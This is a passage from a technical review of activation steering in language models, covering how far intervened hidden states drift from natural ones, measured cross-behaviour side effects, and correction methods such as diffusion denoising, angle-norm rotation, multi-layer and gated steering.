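B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

For the altered state, the units output 0, 0 and 0.5. Its scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and c − 0.5 for C. The network breaks ties between A and B in favour of A, so the intervention appears to work. But when c is above 0.75, C has the highest score.

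A natural A state with unit outputs of 0.25, 0 and 0 has the same scores for A and B as the altered state, but its score for C is only c − 1. Its answer changes to C only when c is above 1.25, and the other natural A state's answer changes only above 1.5. If c is 1, all natural A states still lead to "A" while the altered state leads to "C". A researcher who tested only values of c below 0.75 would not see this difference. The paper gives 1 as the limit below which natural states are safe, but its equations give 1.25.

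Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every possible context, which nobody can do. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far altered states diverge from those that ordinary text produces, repeating interventions in different contexts, and checking which units become active.

They also propose an automatic check. A program finds the natural states closest to the altered one, fits a flat surface through them and isolates the part of the altered state that lies off this surface. It then adds that part to many natural states and records whether the output changes. In the toy network, this part is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the natural A state (1, 0, 1, 0) raises the score from 0.25 to 0.5, so the program would classify the divergence as harmful. The check can miss a dormant change if the sample lacks the context that triggers it.

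These examples show that hidden pathways and dormant changes can occur, but they do not show how common they are, because the networks are tiny and were built to demonstrate them. The measurements in language models show that altered states diverge from natural ones, but not whether they activate pathways that natural states leave idle.

### Training interventions to stay closer

Some methods, such as diffusion-based correction, move a state back towards natural ones after an intervention. Grant and colleagues instead change how DAS learns its coordinates, keeping the model's weights fixed. DAS is normally trained only to produce the right output after a swap. They add the Counterfactual Latent loss, which penalizes the altered state more the further it is from natural states with the same meaning.

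If a swap should produce a state that encodes France and 1900, for example, they collect natural states that encode both and take the average, h_CL. For the altered state ĥ, the penalty is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The formula covers both distance and direction. A weight ε sets how much the penalty counts beside the usual training objective.

Grant and colleagues tested this in a 7-billion-parameter language model. With small values of ε, the Earth Mover's Distance fell while accuracy, the share of swaps that led to the predicted output, stayed about the same. The method needs natural examples of each combination of values. The existing dataset contained few, so they had to generate a matching text for every swap.

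A second experiment used artificial hidden states in ten classes and a small network trained to tell the classes apart. The penalty was applied only to the coordinates that affect the output, and it replaced the usual objective. The Earth Mover's Distance along those coordinates fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 99.7 to 99.9 per cent.

The more useful result is that training with the penalty gave higher accuracy on new classes than the usual objective. Grant and colleagues learned the coordinates on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance measured in training explained 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the new classes, and a 0.1 increase in distance was associated with a 3.4 percentage point drop in accuracy. The runs used three different training objectives, so other differences between the runs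 may explain part of this relationship.

Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways may be present even when divergence is smaller. The method also relies on averages, so it may work less well when natural states with the same meaning form several separate groups. In the artificial data, each class forms a single cluster, so its average resembles a typical member. In the toy network, however, the penalty would pull altered states towards an average that the network does not classify as A.

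## Unintended changes in behaviour when the text stays fluent

A steered model can write fluent text and still behave in unintended ways, for instance by asking fewer questions or admitting less doubt. Every token in such an answer can look normal, so perplexity and repetition counts can miss the change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) searched for such changes systematically. They defined 67 behaviours, such as empathy, citing sources and adding tests to code, made a steering vector for each, and measured how each vector changed the other behaviours in three open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

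### How one behaviour's effect on another is measured

The results for each model form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry shows how much steering the row's behaviour changed the column's behaviour.

Before measuring any side effects, Ong and colleagues looked for the range of strengths at which each vector left the text intact. Every sampled response had to have a perplexity under the unsteered model that rose by at most 20 per cent, and at least 30 per cent unique content. The second check is needed to catch repetitive loops, which lower perplexity. This check is lenient, so the screen removes broken text more reliably than clumsy text. Three vectors in Gemma-3-4B were applied at 2.5 times the limit that a later check set for them, but they account for only 3 per cent of that model's side effects.

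For each vector, the model then answered 96 prompts four times at each of five evenly spaced strengths, from negative to positive. The prompts ranged from ambiguous requests to coding tasks and messages from upset customers, because a behaviour such as empathy can change only when the prompt calls for it. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

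Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strengths for thoroughness are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. On one prompt, the average scores for uncertainty disclosure (stating openly how sure an answer is) are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The best-fitting line through these points has a slope of 10. The matrix entry for steered behaviour i and measured behaviour j is the average slope over all prompts p:

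M_ij = (1/96) Σ_p slope_ijp

If the average slope is also 10, multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.04, gives a total change of 0.4 points.

To test whether an entry could be due to chance, Ong and colleagues divide it by its standard error:

t_ij = M_ij / (s_ij / √96)

Here s_ij is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts. If the average slope is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, t is 3.3. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about once in 700 tests, so a few of each model's more than 3,000 pairs would reach it by luck. The researchers therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep the expected share of false findings among the significant entries below 5 per cent.

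### How common the side effects are

Among the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed their target behaviour, 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour.

The median side effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (making unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. Steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points. In a small control experiment, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

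A single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in each matrix. It runs from terse answers to elaborate ones with examples and extra suggestions. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern. A model based on response length accounted for at most 19 per cent of the variance, and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted the scores for length. Between 43 and 50 per cent of the significant effects lie mostly outside this pattern.

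All these results depend on the judge model. A second judge from another model family ranked a sample of responses almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, but the evidence from human ratings is weaker. One of the researchers rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the correlation reached the chosen pass mark of 0.70 for only four of them. The researcher also produced these ratings by correcting a language model's drafts. The two judges' scores may therefore agree without matching what people mean by, for example, initiative.

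### When two behaviours affect each other in opposite directions

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness increases uncertainty disclosure, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure reduces thoroughness. The paper doesn't explain this asymmetry. One possible reason is that a thorough answer covers everything relevant, including what is uncertain, while an answer that starts with a statement of uncertainty may end there.

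The two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases where both were significant. All 39 opposite-sign pairs in Gemma-3-4B and 46 of the 53 in Qwen passed a stricter test of both effects together.

The cosine similarity of two steering vectors, a common predictor of side effects, cannot capture this asymmetry because the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A. When Ong and colleagues tested it on behaviours left out of the fitting, it explained 6, 1 and 19 per cent of the variance in the three models. The best variant reached 23 per cent, but they chose the best variant for each model after seeing the results, which someone predicting side effects in advance could not do.

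Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. Each matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, the average of the two effects in each pair, and an antisymmetric part, half their difference. The symmetric part accounts for 59 to 65 per cent of the sum of squared entries. That share is somewhat inflated because it includes each vector's effect on its own behaviour, but a symmetric measure could probably still explain far more than 23 per cent. Cosine similarity must therefore also miss effects that are the same in both directions. Similarity to the refusal vector also didn't predict changes in refusal, so a low value is no evidence that a vector is safe.

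### Forecasting a side effect from unsteered text

The forecast that Ong and colleagues propose represents the steered and measured behaviours differently. The steered behaviour is represented by its steering vector, v_i. The measured behaviour is represented by a probe, r_j, a vector fitted to predict the judge's score from hidden states four or five layers later. A matrix W, also fitted on ordinary text, predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one. The forecast is

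M̂_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

Fitting the probes and W takes 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model, compared with about 128,000 steered responses for the full matrix.

An example with two-number states shows how this forecast can differ between the two directions. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, and the steering vectors are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for uncertainty disclosure, so their cosine similarity is zero. If the probe for thoroughness is (1, −0.4) and the probe for uncertainty disclosure is (0.3, 1), the forecast effect of thoroughness on uncertainty disclosure is (1, 0) · (0.3, 1) = 0.3. The forecast in the other direction is (0, 1) · (1, −0.4) = −0.4. The signs of both forecasts match those observed in Gemma-3-4B.

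To test the forecast, the researchers left out one behaviour at a time and compared the predicted ranking of its effects with the measured ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.27 to 0.39, depending on the model and on whether the missing behaviour was the steered or the measured one. Plain cosine similarity achieved 0.14 to 0.28. Noise in the measurements would limit even a perfect forecast to between 0.79 and 0.91. The test used only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, and with all 67 the forecast's correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.30.

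The forecast looks better at predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. For the tenth of effects it ranked largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. But cosine similarity was right 66 to 75 per cent of the time for its own top tenth, and in every model the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. A clearer advantage is that the forecast also works for behaviours without a usable steering vector, because it needs only a probe for the measured behaviour.

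However, the forecast misses most large side effects. The top tenth of forecasts contained only 18 to 23 per cent of the largest measured effects. Ranking behaviours by how much other vectors had changed them found large effects more accurately, but this requires steering experiments. An engineer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but a forecast of small side effects would not show that a vector is safe.

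The total amount of unintended change is easier to predict than the effect on one particular behaviour. Ranking vectors by the length of Wv gave a correlation of 0.51 to 0.79 with their total side effects, although differences in steering strength explain part of this. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses another measure, the expected shift of hidden states towards directions other than the target. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, its correlation with accuracy across six benchmarks was stronger than −0.9. This result doesn't conflict with the poor performance of cosine similarity, because total damage and the effect on one behaviour are different things.

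### Three kinds of specificity

Researchers often check for side effects with fluency scores and general benchmarks. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that these checks cover only one part of specificity, the degree to which steering changes the intended property and nothing else. They distinguish three kinds:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact.
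- Control specificity means that behaviour closely related to the target stays intact.
- Robustness specificity means that this related behaviour also stays intact when the input changes, for example when it contains misleading text.

Eight of twelve earlier methods and benchmarks in their survey included a check of general specificity, two examined control specificity at least in part, and none tested robustness specificity.

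One experiment steers models to follow a supplied passage when it contradicts what they learned in training. Asked who won the 1994 American college basketball championship, a model may answer from memory with the correct team, Arkansas. If a passage names Duke instead, the steered model should answer "Duke". It should still answer "Arkansas" if there is no passage, or if the passage says only that Kentucky won in 1996.

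The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a vector made from the difference between averages.

| Test | What it measures | Unsteered (%) | Steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage with a changed answer | Intended effect | 35 | 52 |
| MMLU | General specificity | 55 | 62 |
| GSM8K | General specificity | 45 | 45 |
| No passage | Control specificity | 49 | 48 |
| Irrelevant passage | Robustness specificity | 46 | 25 |

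Perplexity also improved, from 3.84 to 3.33, so the problem appears only in the last test. Accuracy with an irrelevant passage fell by 10 to 25 points in all 20 combinations of four models and five steering methods. General specificity held in most combinations, but one method, which fits the vector directly to example answers, lowered the 8B Llama model's MMLU score by 27 points.

The failure may be the vector's intended effect occurring where it is unwanted. The vector's training examples favour answers from the passage, and none contains an irrelevant passage. Goyal and Daumé III added examples without a passage to preserve answers from memory, but these provide no contrast between useful and useless passages. In a second application, they found that steering could weaken a model's safety behaviour even when standard tests showed little change.

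Benchmark scores can also stay almost the same while next-token probabilities shift. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), steering a 1.5-billion-parameter model at strength 20 produced a KL divergence of 0.076 at the steered position, compared with 0.041 for a random vector. MMLU accuracy fell from 42.3 to 40.0 per cent, a difference within sampling error on 1,000 questions.

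*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven measures of side effects in two Gemma-2 models. The ranking of steering methods varied between measures, so a wider set of tests can change which method looks best. Side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, though weak steering sometimes improved scores on properties it was not meant to change. No steering method had a clear overall advantage over prompting.

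### Why steered summaries showed few side effects

Braun and colleagues found much less interference in their steered summaries. Steering topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability mostly had little effect on the other three until the text broke down. The exception was that steering toxicity made summaries more negative in Qwen3-32B, although steering sentiment did not noticeably change toxicity.

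The small number of properties could explain part of the difference. Four properties give twelve possible side effects, but the three on toxicity are hard to detect. Unsteered summaries contain almost no toxic language, so toxicity can't fall much, and safety training makes it hard to increase. Braun and colleagues found one side effect among the other nine. If a third of pairs interact, as in Gemma-3-4B, the chance of finding at most one in nine is about 15 per cent. If half do, as in Qwen2.5-7B, it is about 2 per cent. These estimates treat the pairs as independent, but they suggest that the small number of properties is not the whole explanation.

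The kind of property probably matters more. The main pattern Ong and colleagues report is a change in how much a model elaborates with examples, suggestions and next steps. A summary has little room for such additions, because the article supplies the content and the prompt sets the number of sentences. The standards of evidence also differ. Ong and colleagues tested each pair statistically on nearly 2,000 responses, whereas Braun and colleagues looked for meaningful changes in classifier scores across steering strengths. A shift of 0.2 points on the judge's four-point scale corresponds to about 0.13 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, which is easy to overlook in a graph.

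Results from prompting support this explanation, because they show the same contrast between summaries and conversations without anyone altering a hidden state. Braun and colleagues found that prompts, like steering vectors, mostly left a summary's other properties unchanged. In conversations, however, prompts also have side effects. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found them in tests of twelve styles on three models. When the prompt asked for a concise answer, a judge model rated the result as more expert than a neutral answer in only 25.6 per cent of comparisons.

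Adding a second steering vector to repair a side effect can undo the intended change. In Llama-3-8B, Cho and colleagues combined a prompt for concise answers with a vector for expertise. Compared with neutral answers, the resulting answers seemed more expert in 66 per cent of comparisons, up from 28 per cent, but more concise in 37 per cent, down from 81 per cent.

Side effects can also depend on a model's training. In an experiment on Qwen3.5-9B in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering towards one behaviour left the rate of a second at 0 per cent at every layer and strength tested. After fine-tuning, steering towards the first behaviour also produced the second. A cross-effect matrix measured on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next version.

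## Methods that keep altered states close to natural ones

If unnatural hidden states cause bad output, making them more natural should improve it. The map W_a and StateBridge do this for final states used as model input, and the Counterfactual Latent loss in Grant and colleagues does it for patched states. These corrections also help identify which deviations cause bad output. If removing one kind of deviation makes the text more fluent and the steering still has the same effect, that deviation contributed to the problem. If the steering effect has weakened, the result means little, because weaker steering also makes text more fluent.

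### Adding noise and removing it again

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model to produce natural hidden states. They ran Llama models on web text, collected a billion states from a middle layer and mixed each one with random noise:

z_t = (1 − t)z_0 + tε

Here z_0 is the natural state, with every entry rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise is ε, and t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network takes z_t and t as inputs and learns to predict ε − z_0, the direction from the state to the noise. Small steps in the opposite direction then remove the noise.

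To correct a steered state, the program does the following:

1. It adds the steering vector, h′ = h + αv.
2. It rescales the entries of h′ and mixes the result with an equal share of noise (t = 0.5).
3. It removes the noise in about 20 steps.
4. It restores the original scale and passes the state to the next layer.

The noise hides the details of the steered state, and the network replaces them with details typical of natural states. Luo and colleagues expect a strong property such as positive sentiment to survive this process, just as the main content of a picture survives when the same technique corrects an unrealistic image.

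They set the strength relative to the length of ordinary states:

α = r × (average length of a hidden state)

The average length of the hidden state was 11.6 in the sentiment and autoencoder experiments. With a vector of length one, r = 1 therefore adds a change as long as a typical state.

The diffusion model imitates real states well but imperfectly. Luo and colleagues compared its states with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which depends on the averages of the entries and how they vary together. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real states and 6.91 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The correction also does a little damage of its own. Applied to unsteered states at every ordinary token, it raised the base model's perplexity by about 5 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for the autoencoder.

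It can also weaken the steering. Suppose the natural values of one rescaled entry follow a bell curve and are independent of all other entries, and steering pushes this entry to 5. Mixing in the noise leaves 2.5 plus a random amount, and an ideal denoiser turns this into about 3.5 on average. The correction only shrinks such an entry by 29 per cent, whatever its size, and adds noise. Real entries depend on one another, so the denoiser can recover more, but some loss of steering is likely.

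### More of the concept at the same fluency

Luo and colleagues handled this problem by varying the steering strength with and without the correction and plotting the concept score against fluency. They tested sentiment, 500 concepts from a sparse autoencoder, and three character traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. In each test, the corrected states gave a better combination of concept score and fluency, so the gain doesn't come only from steering less.

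For positive sentiment, average fluency was the same at r = 1.2 without correction as at r = 1.6 with it. Given the opening "as a young child", the uncorrected model repeated "I was a very good student", while the corrected one wrote about being fascinated by a story. In another example, the uncorrected model produced a string of zeros after "a new 1,000", while the corrected one wrote an announcement of a 1,000-kilometre railway line.

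These outputs received equal fluency scores on average because the score is the text's average surprisal under the same language model, and this score favours loops. The comparison therefore probably understates the correction's benefit. However, each continuation was only 20 tokens long, too short to show whether the correction prevents loops or delays them.

In the other two tests, a judge model scored fluency. The printed examples come from settings where fluency was poor with or without the correction. For the evil trait, it was 34 out of 100 in both cases. For the autoencoder's concepts, it was 0.56 out of 2 without the correction and 0.65 with it. At these strengths, the correction mostly made the text express the concept more strongly, but the text was still bad.

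A corrected state can lead to fluent but wrong output. In one example, Luo and colleagues asked the model to solve a cubic equation while steering it towards proper nouns and dates. Without correction, it produced a long list of answer options, each a pair of numbers. With correction, it invented a history in which someone published a "supercomputer equation" in 1983. This matches the steered concept better and reads more like prose, but it doesn't solve the equation. The diffusion model captures how common states are in web text, regardless of whether they suit the question.

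It also handles each token's state separately, so a corrected state can be natural by itself but fit poorly with the states around it. Luo and colleagues leave this problem to models of several tokens at once.

Their comparison of denoisers gives further evidence that resemblance to natural states matters. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, they trained denoisers with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. More training compute improved both the sentiment and the fluency of steered text, mainly at r = 1 and above. Every denoiser received the same amount of noise, so although random noise might break a loop by varying the input, it can't alone explain why the denoisers trained with more compute did better.

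### Is it best to preserve length?

The diffusion correction changes a state's length and direction together. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate them. They write the steered state as

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)v)

where r is the original length and s is the steering vector, scaled to length one. The vector v, also of length one, is the direction of whatever in the original state is at right angles to s. The number γ sets the cosine similarity between the new state and s, and β sets its length relative to the original. With β = 1, the method rotates the state and preserves its length.

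Some researchers prefer rotation because they expect concepts to depend on the direction of a hidden state rather than its length. The evidence supports this expectation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a simple classifier correctly identified the sentiment of film reviews in 92.5 per cent of cases using complete states, 92.4 per cent using only their direction and 53.4 per cent using only their length. The other models and concepts showed the same pattern.

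Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether steering should preserve the hidden state's length by keeping γ fixed and varying β in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic language at every token, three quarters of the way through the layers. The table gives the steered model's perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the change in the steered property in percentage points.

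| γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Property, β = 1 | Property, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

Preserving length is not always best. At γ = 0.7, making the states 20 per cent longer nearly halved perplexity without weakening the steering, and this was the best of the four lengths in all 70 comparisons. Perplexity was still 83 times its normal value, however, which is severe damage. Length therefore explains part of the damage under extreme steering, but almost none under moderate steering at γ = 0.3, which already gives most of the effect.

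These perplexities come from fixed Wikipedia passages, not from the steered models' own text.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a state of fixed length has limited capacity, so a strong concept displaces other information. For a state that starts at right angles to s, the formula implies that rotation to γ = 0.7 shrinks the original content to 71 per cent of its former length, or to 86 per cent with β = 1.2. Ordinary addition to the same angle leaves the original content intact and makes the whole state 40 per cent longer. Addition also caused much less damage than rotation at high γ, as this explanation predicts.

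Aparin and Gaintseva also found that restoring the original length made little difference when they added the same vector at every token instead of aiming for the same angle. The reason may be the very long state at the first token in Llama and Qwen models. Adding a fixed vector hardly changes this state's direction, whereas a method that aims for a fixed angle turns it as far as any other state. Cárdenas Piepereit found that replacing this state destroyed attention for the rest of the response. Aparin and Gaintseva did not repeat the test with the first token left unchanged.

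They also changed the state's direction while keeping its length and γ fixed, by rotating the rest of the state away from v. A rotation of about 11 degrees raised perplexity by 22 to 23 per cent on average. Changes along the directions in which states vary most did more harm (32 to 43 per cent) than changes along random directions (15 to 21 per cent). The comparison covers only two test cases of each kind, but it suggests that changes along natural directions can do more harm than changes along unnatural ones. This makes sense if the natural directions also carry the information that later layers need.

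### Steering several layers at once

The added length also depends on how many layers a researcher steers. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered up to five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. The steering was meant to make the models give the answer that fits the trait on yes-or-no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness. The steering strength was either 1 at every layer or 1/√K at each of K layers.

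The second rule keeps the total added length constant if the vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another. In Llama's middle layers, however, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.65. Adding five equally long vectors with that similarity gives a total length 4.2 times that of one vector at a strength of 1, and 1.9 times at a strength of 1/√5.

Nelwan and Wicaksono counted a severe failure whenever the perplexity of the model's written explanation rose by more than 100. Of the 942 severe failures, 915 came from the combination of Llama, the trait "desire to create allies" and a strength of 1. Of these, 30 occurred with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. No other combination had more than 17 failures, including the same model and trait with the reduced strengths. Limiting the total length therefore prevented nearly all of these failures, but it also reduced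 the total push towards the trait.

A different test shows that some of the added length was unnecessary. Nelwan and Wicaksono built a gate that adds steered layers one at a time, in an order predicted from the prompt, and usually stops when steering another layer no longer makes the intended answer more likely. They compared it with always steering three layers.

| Rule | Average number of layers | Gain in the intended answer (points) | Rise in perplexity | Severe failures |
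|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always three layers | 3.00 | 8.62 | 3.16 | 5 |
| Gate | 2.14 | 8.93 | 2.77 | 3 |
| Choice by perplexity of generated text | 3.12 | 9.05 | 1.88 | 0 |

The gate steered less but had slightly more effect, so a weaker effect does not explain its improvement in perplexity. The improvement is small, and the difference between five failures and three could be chance. Choosing the depth by the perplexity of text generated at each one worked better, partly because the table reports the same measure. It also takes more computation, since the model must generate a text for every depth considered.

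When steering failed, the output degenerated while the length of the final hidden state stayed roughly constant. Nelwan and Wicaksono conclude that the problem was the steering direction dominating the rest of the state, not excessive length. This agrees with the effect of normalisation described earlier, since the length of the added vectors still determines how far they turn the state.

Turning a state in the wrong direction can also change an answer without breaking the text. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered the same layers for every question about a trait, using a set of layers chosen for its high average effect. Out of 2,400 answers, steering one layer changed 12 from right to wrong, while steering five changed 249 from right to wrong and corrected only 228. On the questions that went wrong, the model still gave most of its probability to "Yes" and "No", so a check for broken output would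 have missed the change.

### Steering fewer tokens at random

A researcher can also leave some tokens unsteered. The simplest rule is Bernoulli steering, which adds the vector to each token with probability p. *A Coin Flip Per Token* used this method and found that perplexity and repetition rose with the share of steered tokens. That trend alone doesn't show that skipping tokens is better than steering every token more weakly.

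For small strengths, the effect of steering should grow with the strength λ, and the KL divergence with λ². Steering a random share p of the tokens at strength λ would then give an average effect proportional to pλ and a divergence proportional to pλ². Steering every token at strength pλ would give the same average effect but a divergence proportional to p²λ². With p = 0.25, steering a random share would therefore cause four times as much divergence as steering every token.

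At high strengths this estimate no longer holds, and the unsteered tokens might let the model leave a loop. A fair test of random steering has to compare both methods at the same level of toxicity, not at the same strength.

### Steering only the tokens that seem to need it

Herbster and colleagues choose the tokens with a classifier. Besides restoring honesty under a dishonest system prompt, they tried to restore compassion under a dismissive one. For each token, they measure the projection ρ, the amount of the steering direction v̂ in its hidden state. If ρ is above a boundary m, the state already looks honest and they leave it alone. Below the boundary, one method moves the state to a fixed target s:

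h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂

The other mirrors it across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

At α = 1, a state 3 units below the boundary moves to 3 units above it, while one just below the boundary hardly moves.

They compared both methods against adding a fixed vector at every token. The table lists scores from 0 to 100 for the steered trait and coherence, and MMLU accuracy for the Llama model.

| Test | Score | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Target | Mirror |
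|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, honesty | Trait | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| | Coherence | 94 | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| | MMLU | 82.2 | about 69 | 65.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, compassion | Trait | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| | Coherence | 88 | 87 | 91 | 95 |
| | MMLU | 82.2 | about 75 | 78.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | Trait | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| | Coherence | 94 | 93 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compassion | Trait | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |
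| | Coherence | 91 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Herbster and colleagues conclude that the selective methods preserve abilities better. In Llama, however, mirroring also had the least effect on both traits, so part of its advantage may come from steering less. The target method and the fixed vector had similar effects on honesty, with scores of 77 and 75, but the target method lost more on MMLU. This happened because ordinary text in Llama often falls below the honesty boundary, so the method steered many tokens that needed no correction. The clearest gain without a weaker effect was for compassion in Qwen, where both selective methods raised the trait more than the fixed vector did at the same coherence.

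Leaving the prompt unsteered involves the same trade-off. With the fixed vector in Llama, steering only the response raised coherence from 89 to 91 but lowered honesty from 75 to 38. In the generation-collapse study, steering only the first tokens of a response reduced collapses. That method differs because it concentrates on the part of the response that later text builds on.

To check the results without relying on the judge, Herbster and colleagues measured the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of the steered text under the unsteered model with the honest or compassionate prompt. With the dishonest prompt, even a successful honest answer would have high cross-entropy. In Llama, the selective methods reached their lowest cross-entropy near the steering strengths that the judge also favoured. In Qwen, their cross-entropy when steering towards honesty stayed near that of the unsteered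 dishonest answers, although the judge rated both as coherent. High cross-entropy can therefore result from the wrong content as well as clumsy language.

The measure covers only the first 50 tokens, so it misses failures that develop later, some of which appeared in other measurements. At high strengths, the fixed vector for compassion lengthened Llama's answers from about 360 to 1,000 tokens. In conversations with the vector at its chosen strength, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4 to 18 per cent as the conversation went on, while it stayed stable with mirroring.

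### A gate with a sliding scale

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the sharp boundary with a gate g between 0 and 1:

h′ = (1 − g)h + g·T(h)

The gate is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a hidden state h comes from text with the unwanted property. It sets how far h moves towards T(h), the state that any ordinary steering method would produce. An estimate of 0.1 moves h a tenth of the way, and an estimate of 0.9 moves it nearly all the way. For reducing toxicity, the classifiers were trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

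They varied the overall strength and compared methods at equal toxicity, where the gate gave lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy. For each method, they also picked the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5 per cent and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3 per cent. The gate lowered toxicity further in all nine combinations of three models and three steering methods. With an ordinary steering vector in Qwen2.5-7B, toxicity fell from 29.4 per cent to 14.2 per cent without the gate and 9.8 per cent with it, and perplexity was 11.12 and 11.02 respectively.

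The gain therefore doesn't come from weaker steering on toxic prompts. But Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, where the gate should stay mostly closed. Their figures show that the method degrades harmless text less, but don't show how well the model writes when the gate is open. The toxicity score doesn't show this either, because a classifier may rate nonsense as harmless.

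In a demonstration that used bananas in place of toxic content, ordinary steering turned an unrelated story into computer code, and the gate prevented this. For a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated model's output did not mention bananas, but it read "He lives in the file", followed by a file name and a fragment of algebra. Ordinary steering at half the strength produced a readable sentence that still mentioned bananas.
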